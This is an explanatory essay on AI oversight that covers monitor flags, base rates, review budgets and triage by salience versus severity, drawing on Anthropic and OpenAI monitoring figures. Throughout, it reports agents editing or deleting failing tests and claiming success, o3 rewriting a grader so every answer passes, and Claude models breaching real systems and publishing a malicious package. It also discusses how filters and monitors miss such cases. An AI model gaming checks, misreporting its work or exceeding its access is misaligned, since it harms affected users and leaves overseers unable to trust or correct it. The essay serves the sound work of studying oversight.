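# Warnings as a scarce resource in AI oversight and incident monitoring

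## Flags, reviewers and the limits of attention

AI oversight means watching what AI systems do and stepping in when they go wrong. Much of it now concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other software. Each agent leaves a transcript of what it wrote and did, and a large company's agents produce far more transcripts than its staff could read. The company therefore depends on monitors, which are programs or people that watch activity and flag cases that may need attention.

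AI oversight now also produces more flags than people can read. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first scan alone flagged 9.2 million. Other fields had this problem earlier. Nurses work with alarms and computer security analysts with alerts, and "warning" is the everyday term for all of these. When there are too many to investigate, somebody has to decide which to read first, and it is tempting to start with the most alarming.

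### The path of a flag

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair the software that controls which customers can see which accounts. One automatic test, a short program that runs the software and checks the result, keeps failing. The agent does not find the fault. It edits the test to skip the account that fails, so every test now passes, and it reports the job as complete.

The transcript next goes to a monitor, which may be a simple rule, such as "flag any change that touches both a piece of software and its own test", or a second language model that checks the transcript against written criteria. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends using the simplest mechanism that can do the job: fixed rules for exact violations, a model when the judgement depends on context, an agent when the evidence is spread across a long sequence of actions, and people for the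 final verdict. This recommendation comes from one practitioner's account, and no one has tested it independently.

The flag then goes to triage, where flags are sorted by rule, by model or by hand before review, so that people read some first and some never. A flag on an edited test is easy to overlook at this stage, because programmers change tests for good reasons every day and those changes produce many false alarms that look just like it.

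If the flag survives triage, a reviewer reads the transcript, which is the slow part. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace. The reviewer of the edited test also has to know what the test was meant to catch, because otherwise the edit won't look wrong.

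Review has to end in an action. According to Jarmak, this requires a flag to have a named person who owns the decision, the evidence behind the flag, a choice of verdicts, a clear statement of what work stops while the decision is pending, and an event that restarts that work. A flag without these is only a notification. If the agent keeps working during the review, the reviewer may reject a change that customers are already using.

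The review budget is the number of flags that people can examine properly in a given time. The word "properly" matters because a team can always get through more flags by examining each one less closely.

### Why most flags are false

When misbehaviour is rare, a reviewer who opens a flag will usually find nothing wrong, even if the monitor is very good. Suppose that agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts and that 100 of them contain real misbehaviour. The base rate, which is the share of all transcripts that contain real misbehaviour, is then 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the monitor has a recall of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the real problems, and that it mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts.

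| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless transcripts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor raises 99 true flags and 9,999 false alarms, which are flags on harmless transcripts. Its precision, the share of flags that identify real problems, is 99 divided by 10,098, or just under 1%. Although the monitor flags only 1% of harmless transcripts, 99% of its flags are false alarms because harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by almost ten thousand to one.

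Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this calculation to computer security. He began with a medical test that has the same numbers: 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which in the terms used here reads:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

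Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which touches ten records. One security officer, who has other duties, answers the alarms. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would face around 100 false alarms and two real ones a day.

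He expected the officer to stop responding well before that point, and to ignore even alarms that there was time to investigate. This decline in attention after many flags that needed no action is called alarm fatigue. Axelsson had no computer security experiments to support his prediction, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. His intrusion counts were also assumptions. The arithmetic still holds for any rare problem, and builders of monitors can use it to decide where to put their effort. In the transcript example, raising recall from 99% to 100% leaves precision below 1%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision to 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises precision to about 50%.

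The unflagged transcripts look very safe by comparison, with one bad case among 989,902. But that figure assumes the monitor's recall really is 99%, and recall is the hardest of these numbers to know, since nobody reads the transcripts the monitor didn't flag. Reviewing a random sample of them can show what the monitor misses. If it always missed a kind of failure that occurs in one transcript in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A sample of that size is close to useless for very rare failures, which is one reason Jarmak advises sampling more heavily from the kinds of case where the monitor is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix. Each of these reviews also leaves one fewer for flagged transcripts.

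### When attention is zero-sum

In his 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", the economist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to choose carefully what to spend it on. He added that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the main passages. Monitoring fits that description closely, because the owner of an automated monitor can issue one more flag at almost no expense, while a reviewer may spend half an hour on it.

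Scarce attention becomes zero-sum, meaning that time given to one flag is time taken from another, when both the staff is fixed for the period in question and there are more flags than the staff can review. Reviewing one flag then means allowing the harm that the best unread flag would have prevented. A team that can review 100 of the 10,098 flags above and picks them at random should expect to find about one of the 99 real problems, and would need triage to do better.

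The conflict disappears when the team has spare capacity. If 80 flags arrive and the team can handle 100, people read all of them, and the order affects only how long each one waits. The wait can still matter a great deal when the harm is under way.

Hiring more reviewers also relaxes the limit, though it is slow and has to be funded. A company can't change the size of its team in an afternoon, but it can over a year. A manager who says that alarming cases crowd out the rest is right about a given afternoon, but if the problem lasts all year, the cause may be the budget the company chose.

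The most common response to limited attention is an automated first pass, in which a program examines flags before any person does. Simon's test is that a new part of an organisation saves the others' attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. A program that closes nine flags in ten passes this test, but one that attaches a long summary to every flag may not. Closing flags also risks dismissing real problems. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AIDA, a system that investigates security alerts and sends only some of them on to human analysts. On 1,247 alerts, AIDA still missed seven attacks, though this was substantially fewer than the five approaches it was compared with. The paper cautions that the share of alerts reaching analysts has to be read together with the share of attacks missed. This is sensible, since a system could cut the analysts'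 load to zero by dismissing every alert.

Teams that read every flag quickly still have the same limited attention, and they give less of it to each flag. Jarmak reports an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on covert misbehaviour by AI agents, in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more of the real problems than blanket oversight did, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment used a test arena and the result is for only one false-alarm rate, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a working company.

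### Salience and severity

Reviewers who cannot read every flag must decide which to read first. The natural standard is the expected harm averted per unit of review time, or the chance that a flag is real times the harm that catching it would prevent, divided by the time it takes to review. A flag with a 2% chance of being real can therefore take priority over one with a 50% chance. If the harm at stake is a hundred times greater and both flags take equally long to review, reviewing the unlikely one averts four times as much expected harm. If the unlikely one takes four times as long to review, the two rank equally.

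Reviewers cannot tell from a flag alone how severe a case is, meaning how much harm it will do if nobody acts on it. Severity often becomes clear only after the investigation. But reviewers immediately notice salience, which is how strongly a case draws attention by being vivid, novel or similar to a feared story, regardless of its severity.

An agent stuck in a loop on a disposable test machine writes that it will wipe every server the company owns unless someone stops the loop. It has no access to any server, tries nothing, and the machine shuts down on schedule. Almost anyone would read that transcript first, even though the episode does no harm. A reasonable argument for reading it is that the message may be evidence of what the same model would do with real access. On that argument, the review is valuable for what it teaches reviewers about future cases, and they would learn much less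 from a tenth such message than from the first.

The agent that edited the account test leaves a less striking record, consisting of a small change, a note that the test now matches the software, and passing results. Meanwhile, customers can see one another's accounts, perhaps for months. Jarmak describes this kind of failure more generally: a dashboard shows fewer failures because a check no longer covers the place where they occur.

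Passi and Singh saw a real case of the same type, with much lower stakes, in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed, and only a review of its steps exposed the shortcut.

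Psychology offers an explanation of why the most salient events are not always the most severe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of them famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 chose the one with the famous names, which was the smaller group. Dramatic events also come to mind easily. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) suggest that seeing a house burn probably raises a person's estimate of fire risk more than reading about a fire in the local paper, and that people may grossly underestimate dangers that are hard to imagine or do not come to mind.

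Likeness to a familiar type has a similar effect. In another experiment, participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some believed the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both groups gave nearly the same answers, although their odds should have differed by a factor of more than five. A reviewer could make the same mistake by believing a flag because the transcript resembles a film about a rogue machine, even though 99% of the flags they review are false alarms.

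None of these participants was sorting flags, and many were students or school pupils, so the experiments suggest what reviewers may do but don't measure it. Tversky and Kahneman also thought ease of recall was generally a useful guide, because common events are easier to remember. The bias can also enter before review begins. Their 1973 paper quotes a study of flood plains in which the managers treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. People who write rules for monitors similarly write them for the failures they have seen or can picture, so a failure that nobody pictured produces no flag.

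Reading the salient cases first is therefore risky but has some merit. It is quick, it doesn't require estimating probabilities, and an agent that threatens to wipe the servers will sometimes be able to do it. But this approach fails when the worst harm looks ordinary, and the evidence of that failure is in the cases nobody opened.

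## How AI companies review flags on their own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI agents for much of their own programming and research, and both have published figures on how they check that work. At both companies, a model flags possible problems, and further automated steps discard or rank the flags before people read a few of them. Readers can work out from the figures how much each step discards, but it is much harder to tell how many of the discarded flags pointed to real problems.

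### Anthropic: 100,000 flags a week and 50 readings

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and its staff read about 50. The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and the second from its *Risk Report* (August 2026). In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, use the two figures together to argue that people are dropping out of the review of AI work.

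An automated second stage filters the flags before people read them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says this stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers in AI control, the field that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their intentions. A trajectory is the record of an agent's steps through a task. According to Pistillo and colleagues, an AI system also summarises the cases before people see them.

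Dividing one figure by the other gives one reading for every 2,000 flags, but the two figures describe different months and may not count the same thing. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives July 15 as the report's coverage date. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company extended its automated monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent use in August. The September count may therefore include flags from work that was not yet monitored when the company counted 50 trajectories, and its staff may now read more than 50.

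The units may also differ. Pistillo and colleagues report that one or two in every thousand transcripts receive a flag, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. They cite Anthropic's statement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. If those agents produced all the transcripts, each produced 10 to 20 an hour. A transcript would then cover a few minutes of work, and one trajectory could contain several flagged transcripts. The true ratio could therefore easily be a few times higher or lower than one in 2,000.

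Suppose it is right and 100 of the week's 100,000 flags matter. If the filter were no better than chance, each of those 100 would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a reader, and people would find one every 20 weeks on average. The filter is presumably much better than chance, and the table shows how much better it would need to be.

| How many times likelier than chance a flag that matters is to reach a reader | Flags that matter among the 50 read each week |
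|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 |

Even the perfect filter in the last row leaves 50 of the 100 flags unread. This is worse if the flags are unrelated, and less bad than it looks if many have the same cause, because reading one of those may be enough to fix the fault behind the rest.

The number 50 is also partly a choice. At half an hour each, roughly the reading time of the short agent log described earlier, 50 trajectories take 25 hours, less than one person's working week. Reading 500 would take six or seven people working full time, and reading all 100,000 flags would take about 1,250. These estimates are low, because real trajectories can be far longer than that log and the readers need to understand the research they are checking. Even so, a large company could review several times as many as it does.

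### OpenAI's severity scale

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its system for monitoring internal coding agents had examined tens of millions of trajectories over five months. The main monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models, which had access to the agent's written reasoning and everything it saw and did. The system graded suspicious cases by severity and sent the more severe ones to people within 30 minutes. It graded about 1,000 cases as moderate and none at the highest severity.

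Pistillo and colleagues calculate from this that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of trajectories for review. Over five months, 1,000 cases is about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. The companies have different monitors and amounts of traffic, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it could also be that both set their thresholds to suit the number of reviewers available, in which case the number of escalated cases would be a poor measure of the number of problems.

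OpenAI reserves the top of its scale for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. This ranking makes sense because an agent that deliberately deceives its operators may do so again when it has more access, and if it is in the middle of something harmful, a half-hour delay matters. The company reported no real cases of scheming, sabotage or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

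A scale like this draws attention to cases that look like evidence of bad intent. In one example OpenAI published, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually began writing its own instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI considered this closer to extreme confusion than to a serious attack. Several readers disagreed, and one thought the agent was trying to make the prompts stop. The case got a good deal of expert attention, and it may have deserved it either way as a clue to how the model behaves under strain.

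Such a scale gives lower priority to harm without a motive. OpenAI found that, in general, its models were too eager to get around restrictions to finish what a user had asked for, and it had seen no sign of motives beyond the task. An agent that is only trying to finish, or to appear to have finished, is not scheming in any ordinary sense. If it reports a repair that it never made, the harm depends on what the software does and who relies on it. But a grade based on intent will put that case in the middle or at the bottom, whether the software runs a lunch menu or a payment system.

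### How common the quiet failures are

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) estimated how often agents overstate their success in real work. Zhang works at Transluce, a research organisation that makes tools for examining AI agents. The study covers 8,600 sessions from Transluce's own use of agents and from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. A language model judged each session against a written rubric for "overselling success", which includes declaring unfinished work done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of software tests to a new format. It failed to convert one test, deleted it, and reported the conversion as complete, with a green tick.

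The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions (about four). The rates for agents that weakened the review of their work without permission were similar, at 1.9% and 0.0%. Zhang adjusted the rubric to avoid false alarms among the severe cases, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The eighteenfold difference in overselling between the two groups of programmers matters more, because it means nobody can confidently apply either rate to a third group.

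As a rough guide, a company whose agents run 10,000 sessions a week would have between 10 and 180 cases of severe overselling. At the upper end, reading every case would take more than three times a budget of 50 readings, for this kind of failure alone.

Even the lower of Zhang's two rates is at least ten times the share of trajectories that OpenAI escalated. Either OpenAI's agents oversell their work much less often than Transluce's, or most overselling falls below "moderate" on OpenAI's scale. Both could be true, since many cases of overselling do little damage and users notice some of them within minutes.

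Zhang's definition of "severe" combines two tests, one mostly about how noticeable the misbehaviour was and the other about harm. A session qualifies if the misbehaviour was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent) or if it had serious consequences, such as destructive actions that are hard to undo. A blatant lie about a trivial script therefore counts as severe, and so does a subtle lie that leads to unreviewed code reaching customers. This is reasonable for measuring how often agents misbehave, but a team that used the same label to decide what to read first would be mixing conspicuous cases with harmful ones.

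### A priority score for every conversation

Anthropic has gone furthest in automating the order in which reviewers read conversations when it monitors customers for harmful use of Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding, prompted by a short instruction that the user does not see. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and a priority score for human review, with a one-sentence explanation.

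The method needs little extra computation because the model has just processed the whole conversation and still holds the intermediate results in memory. A separate monitor would have to process the conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computation at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate monitors.

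The priority score estimates the urgency that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, would assign to a case. According to the same report, Mythos Preview first applied Anthropic's full safety rules to example conversations and wrote assessments, which Claude learned to reproduce. Anthropic then trained Claude further by trial and reward, and one of the six things it rewarded was a priority score close to the stronger model's.

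When set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the system on Claude Fable 5 catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It probably catches a larger share of the high-priority conversations because they are easier to tell apart from harmless ones. A conversation about building a weapon looks very different from ordinary traffic, while a mildly suspicious question about network settings looks like thousands of innocent ones. A threshold high enough to keep false alarms down to 1% excludes most of those innocent questions, but also misses some of the mildly harmful ones.

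The misses are therefore concentrated among the lower-priority cases. If a fifth of the harmful conversations are high-priority, catching 94% of those and 78% overall implies catching 74% of the rest, so the system misses 6% of the high-priority cases and 26% of the others. A filter should fail this way if the priorities are right. But if the stronger model underrates some kind of harm because it looks ordinary, Claude learns to underrate it too, and the filter can move the bias from the reader to an earlier stage. The measured recall does not fall, because it is measured against the stronger model's verdicts.

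The next step saves more attention. According to the Chinese report, the system groups flags by customer organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to the safety team. If an innocent account has 20 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, its chance of collecting three or more in one day is about 1 in 1,000. An account that attempts something harmful in all 20 would almost certainly collect at least three. Grouping works less well for customers whose honest work always looks suspicious, such as security companies, because their false flags are not independent. It is also better at catching repeated misuse than a single conversation that could do great damage.

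Zhang and colleagues report that since June the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one instance it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and that Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The method's recall also increases with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same false-alarm rate.

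### AI auditors and their false alarms

The Anthropic result compares one model's judgement with another's, whereas *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) compares models' judgements with people's. In 2025, staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, labelled some of its agent logs by hand for misbehaviour and tested how well models could find the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated the test on METR's logs with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second set of logs, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

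The strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to get a high score, when they wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless logs. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a program that solves contest problems. The model found that it shared some code with the program that would grade it, and changed the grading function so that every answer passed. Every auditor recognised this as cheating. The best auditors caught about 80% of the sandbagging, but those cases were mostly artificial. Researchers had told the models to do badly and then removed the instruction from the log.

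OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that the auditors in the study caught about 98% of reward hacking, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, higher than most of the monitors described so far would achieve. An auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would reach that precision if about 3% of the logs contained misbehaviour. At 1.8%, the higher of Transluce's rates for overselling, the same auditor would raise almost three false alarms for each real catch. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 50.

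Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not good enough where nearly every case must be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A company estimating a rate can correct for an auditor's known errors and have people check only a sample of the flags, whereas someone has to review every flag if the aim is to stop individual cases.

Automated reading also costs money. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It also had 1.2 million pieces of text from a message board the agents had set up. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis, or about $300 per transcript if the message board is left out. METR still warned that its AI analysts may have made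 mistakes that nobody caught. Investigating one known disaster can justify that expense, but a company routinely monitoring 50 million transcripts a week cannot spend anywhere near $300 on each.

### The search through 481 million transcripts

The Hugging Face attack also set off the largest review that any AI company has described. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, 2026, and Anthropic responded by searching its own records for anything similar. This first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, and AI agents did most of the searching. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, describes three incidents in which Claude models doing hacking exercises reached the real internet and broke into real organisations' systems.

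In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found another set in which the models had also had internet access. A scan of that set turned up a fourth incident, a break-in involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had happened in January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and published the results in September.

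The first stage, a scan for signs of internet access, removed 98% of the transcripts. Reading the remaining 9.2 million at half an hour each would have taken one person about 2,300 years of full-time work. Claude did the second stage and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity. Those four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million.

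Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but only weak evidence that the search misses little. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The four were also alike, since all took place in exercises that one outside partner had built, and Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the wider search.

In this case, following up the alarming story uncovered real harm. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anyone ranking the year's transcripts by expected harm would have wanted to read that one early. It came to light because of news from a competitor, a clear case of salience directing attention to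 the right place. But the search was for one kind of problem, so a transcript in which an agent deleted a failing test and reported success could have passed through both stages without anyone learning of it.

A faster search would not have prevented the damage either, because a review after the event can only limit further damage. Anthropic has since tested monitors that block a dangerous action as it happens, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. These monitors don't take up a reviewer's time, but they stop legitimate work when they are wrong. Asking a person to approve each action instead, as coding tools do with permission prompts, only creates another queue for people to review.

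### Two readings of the same figures

The companies argue that automation helps a small number of human reviewers find many more serious cases, and their figures support this. If 100 serious cases were hidden among 50 million transcripts and people reviewed 50 random transcripts a week, they would find one case every 10,000 weeks on average. If monitors flagged two transcripts in every thousand and missed none of the 100, people reviewing 50 flagged transcripts a week would find one every 20 weeks, even if the filter after the monitors did nothing useful. A good filter could reduce that to days. The search for internet access and the 100,000 violations from one customer are examples of what no human team could have done without automation.

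Pistillo and colleagues look at the same arrangement and conclude that human review is becoming marginal. They estimate that people read about 0.0001% of Anthropic's agent activity, or less. In what they call "handoff", companies pass AI research, then the checking of that research, and finally the decisions about it to AI agents. They reason that a process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so once agents do most of the work, the people who check it become the bottleneck. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Reviewers who cannot keep up must either approve work they have not understood or pass the checking to more agents, and companies that wait for them are at a competitive disadvantage.

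The share of agent activity that people read is limited evidence about safety, because most of that activity is harmless. If agents did ten times as much harmless work next year and people read the same amount, the share would fall by about nine-tenths without anyone being less safe. A better objection is that people now see only what AI systems select and summarise for them. If those systems share a blind spot with the agents they check, people will not discover it by reading more of what the systems pass on. Pistillo and colleagues worry most about agents that deliberately protect one another or their successors, but the objection applies equally to honest monitors that mistake an agent's overselling of its work for success.

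Both readings therefore depend on how many important flags the filter discards, which outsiders have had little opportunity to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the relevant section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Pistillo and colleagues want a common reporting standard because companies now choose what to disclose about handoff and how to measure it, even if they may be legally required to report individual incidents.

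Evaluators with that access could read a random sample of the discarded flags. If 100 in every 100,000 flags matter and the filter discards nearly all of those 100, they would need to read about 3,000, as in the earlier sampling example. At 50 a week, that would take Anthropic's reviewers 60 weeks, even if they did nothing else. It would take less work to put transcripts with known problems into the queue and count how many reach a reader. A few hundred would give a fair estimate of the filter's recall, but only for the kinds of failure someone thought to include.

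## A worked review queue: what happens when alarming cases go first

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published figures do not show how much harm reviewers would have prevented by reading flags in a different order. To calculate that, we would need to know how many of the unread flags were real problems and how much harm each one did. In a hypothetical queue, we can choose both numbers, and readers can change them one at a time.

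### The invented queue

Suppose a company's monitors raise 1,000 loud flags and 2,000 quiet ones in one week. A loud flag marks a transcript that would alarm almost anyone, such as one in which an agent threatens to wipe every server. A quiet flag marks something that looks like ordinary work, such as an edited test. Twenty of the loud flags point to real problems, each of which will do 10 units of harm if nobody acts. Of the quiet flags, 400 point to real problems, each of which will do 2 units. A unit can be any fixed amount, such as $1,000 of damage.

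Reviewers can check 500 flags in the week. Each review takes the same amount of time, and a reviewer always recognises a real problem and prevents all of its harm. These assumptions are optimistic. Real reviewers tire, as Turan's simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes, and people who learn what inspectors look for may adapt.

| | Loud flags | Quiet flags |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 2,000 |
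| Real problems | 20 | 400 |
| Precision | 2% | 20% |
| Harm per real problem | 10 | 2 |
| Harm averted per review | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total harm at stake | 200 | 800 |

A team that spends all 500 reviews on loud flags averts 100 units of harm on average, compared with 200 if it spends them on quiet flags. Reviewing 500 flags drawn at random from the whole queue would avert about 167, so putting loud flags first is worse here than no triage. Doubling the team's capacity to 1,000 reviews and still putting loud flags first would avert 200 units, the same as the original team could avert by reviewing quiet flags.

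Rankings that do worse than chance also occur in practice. *CT0* (2026) tested a language model that ranked groups of security alerts when there was time to review only a quarter of them. A random quarter would contain about 25% of the groups that mattered. The model's selection contained 6.0%, while ranking by the number of alerts captured 42.4%. The model was given only the alerts' type and a rough count, and the paper limits its negative conclusion to those inputs. AI control researchers also score monitors by what they catch at a fixed audit budget.

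Reviewers can choose the wrong order without being badly mistaken. Suppose they go by impression, and vividness makes a loud flag seem more valuable to review than it is. If they overrate it by a factor of 1.9, they still read the quiet flags first and lose nothing. At a factor of 2.1, a loud flag seems to be worth 0.42 units, so they spend all 500 reviews on the loud list and avert half as much harm. The change is this sudden because every flag on a list has the same value, and it would be more gradual in a mixed queue. A factor of two is a modest error, given that people in the engineer and lawyer experiment described earlier almost ignored a more than fivefold difference in the odds.

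*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured a similar effect in language models' answers to financial questions. It compared two rules for choosing which 20% of the answers to review. The first rule used four-fifths of the reviews on visibly uncertain answers and chose the rest with a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of error. The second rule chose all of them with the probe. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, the first rule caught 16% of the confidently wrong answers and the second caught 26%. Both rules caught about the same number of errors overall, so a team that counted only total errors would not have noticed that the first rule missed more of the confident ones.

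### When loud flags should go first

The loud flags should go first if a real loud case does more than 20 units of harm. At 30 units per case, reading the loud flags averts 300 units of harm, while reading the quiet flags still averts 200. Loud flags in this example are a tenth as likely to be real as quiet ones, so they deserve priority only if a real loud case does more than ten times as much harm as a real quiet one.

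That condition is easier to meet than it may seem, because the relevant figure is the average harm. Suppose that nine in ten loud cases do 10 units of harm each and the tenth does 200. The average is 29, which is enough to put the loud flags first, even though a typical one still does only 10. A team that reviews alarming cases first may be betting on rare catastrophes in this way. The bet is reasonable, but it depends on an estimate of the worst case that few teams can check, and a vivid story can inflate that estimate too.

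Reviewers also can't always prevent the harm they find. If the agent in a loud case has usually finished before anyone reads the flag, and a review prevents only half the damage, a loud flag is worth 0.1 units. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) add ease of correction to the earlier measure of a review's worth. They tested the resulting formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by the formula caught almost the same number of wrong answers as ranking by risk alone, but about 102 of the errors it caught could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 for risk alone. The test used fixed rules to decide which errors were correctable and involved no human reviewers.

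When Park and colleagues weighted each error by its severity, the formula left more harm in place than the risk ranking did, because many of the severe errors were hard to correct. In the run they break down by type of error, the formula selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. A team that ranked its flags this way would be efficient but would never learn about that kind of error.

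A flag can also merit a higher place in the queue because it is quick to review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In one version, reviewers checked every specific problem that an AI system had flagged, then turned to the unflagged cases. In another, they worked strictly in order of risk, highest first. Checking the flags first generally left fewer payment errors for the same staff time, probably because reviewers could go straight to the flagged part of the file.

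A review also does little good if its outcome is obvious in advance. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study platforms where software can remove posts automatically. They note that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. If the software is almost certain that a post is harmful, it can remove the post, and a reviewer would only agree. Reviewers do more good on posts where they are likely to overturn the automatic decision. In the invented queue, nothing happens to an unread flag. If the company could instead automatically halt every agent that threatened a server, the most alarming flags might need reviewers least, except to release agents halted by mistake.

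### Splitting the budget between two lists

So far every flag on a list has had the same value, which makes the best choice all or nothing. Real monitors usually rank their flags, and precision falls further down the list. Suppose the chance that a loud flag is real starts at 8% and falls steadily to zero at the 500th flag, while the chance for a quiet flag starts at 40% and falls steadily to zero at the 2,000th. The loud list still contains 20 real problems and the quiet list 400. The first review on either list now averts 0.8 units, but the value of each further review falls four times as fast on the loud list.

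| Loud reviews | Quiet reviews | Value of last loud review | Value of last quiet review | Total harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | – | 200 |
| 250 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 338 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 360 |
| 0 | 500 | – | 0.60 | 350 |

With an even split, moving one review from the loud list to the quiet list loses 0.40 units and gains 0.70. Moves like this keep adding value until the last review on each list is worth the same, at 100 loud and 400 quiet. This is the rule of equal marginal value, where "marginal" refers to the last review. A list gets no reviews, as in the original queue, if even its first flag is worth less than the last flag reviewers can get to on the other list.

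*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves a general version for people and AI models that each handle a fixed share of the tasks. The best policy takes each person's or model's expected performance on a task, subtracts a constant called a shadow price, which represents what their time would be worth on other tasks, and gives the task to whichever has the highest result. In the example, a review has a shadow price of 0.64 units, so flags worth less than that should go unread, and adding one more review would avert about 0.64 units of harm.

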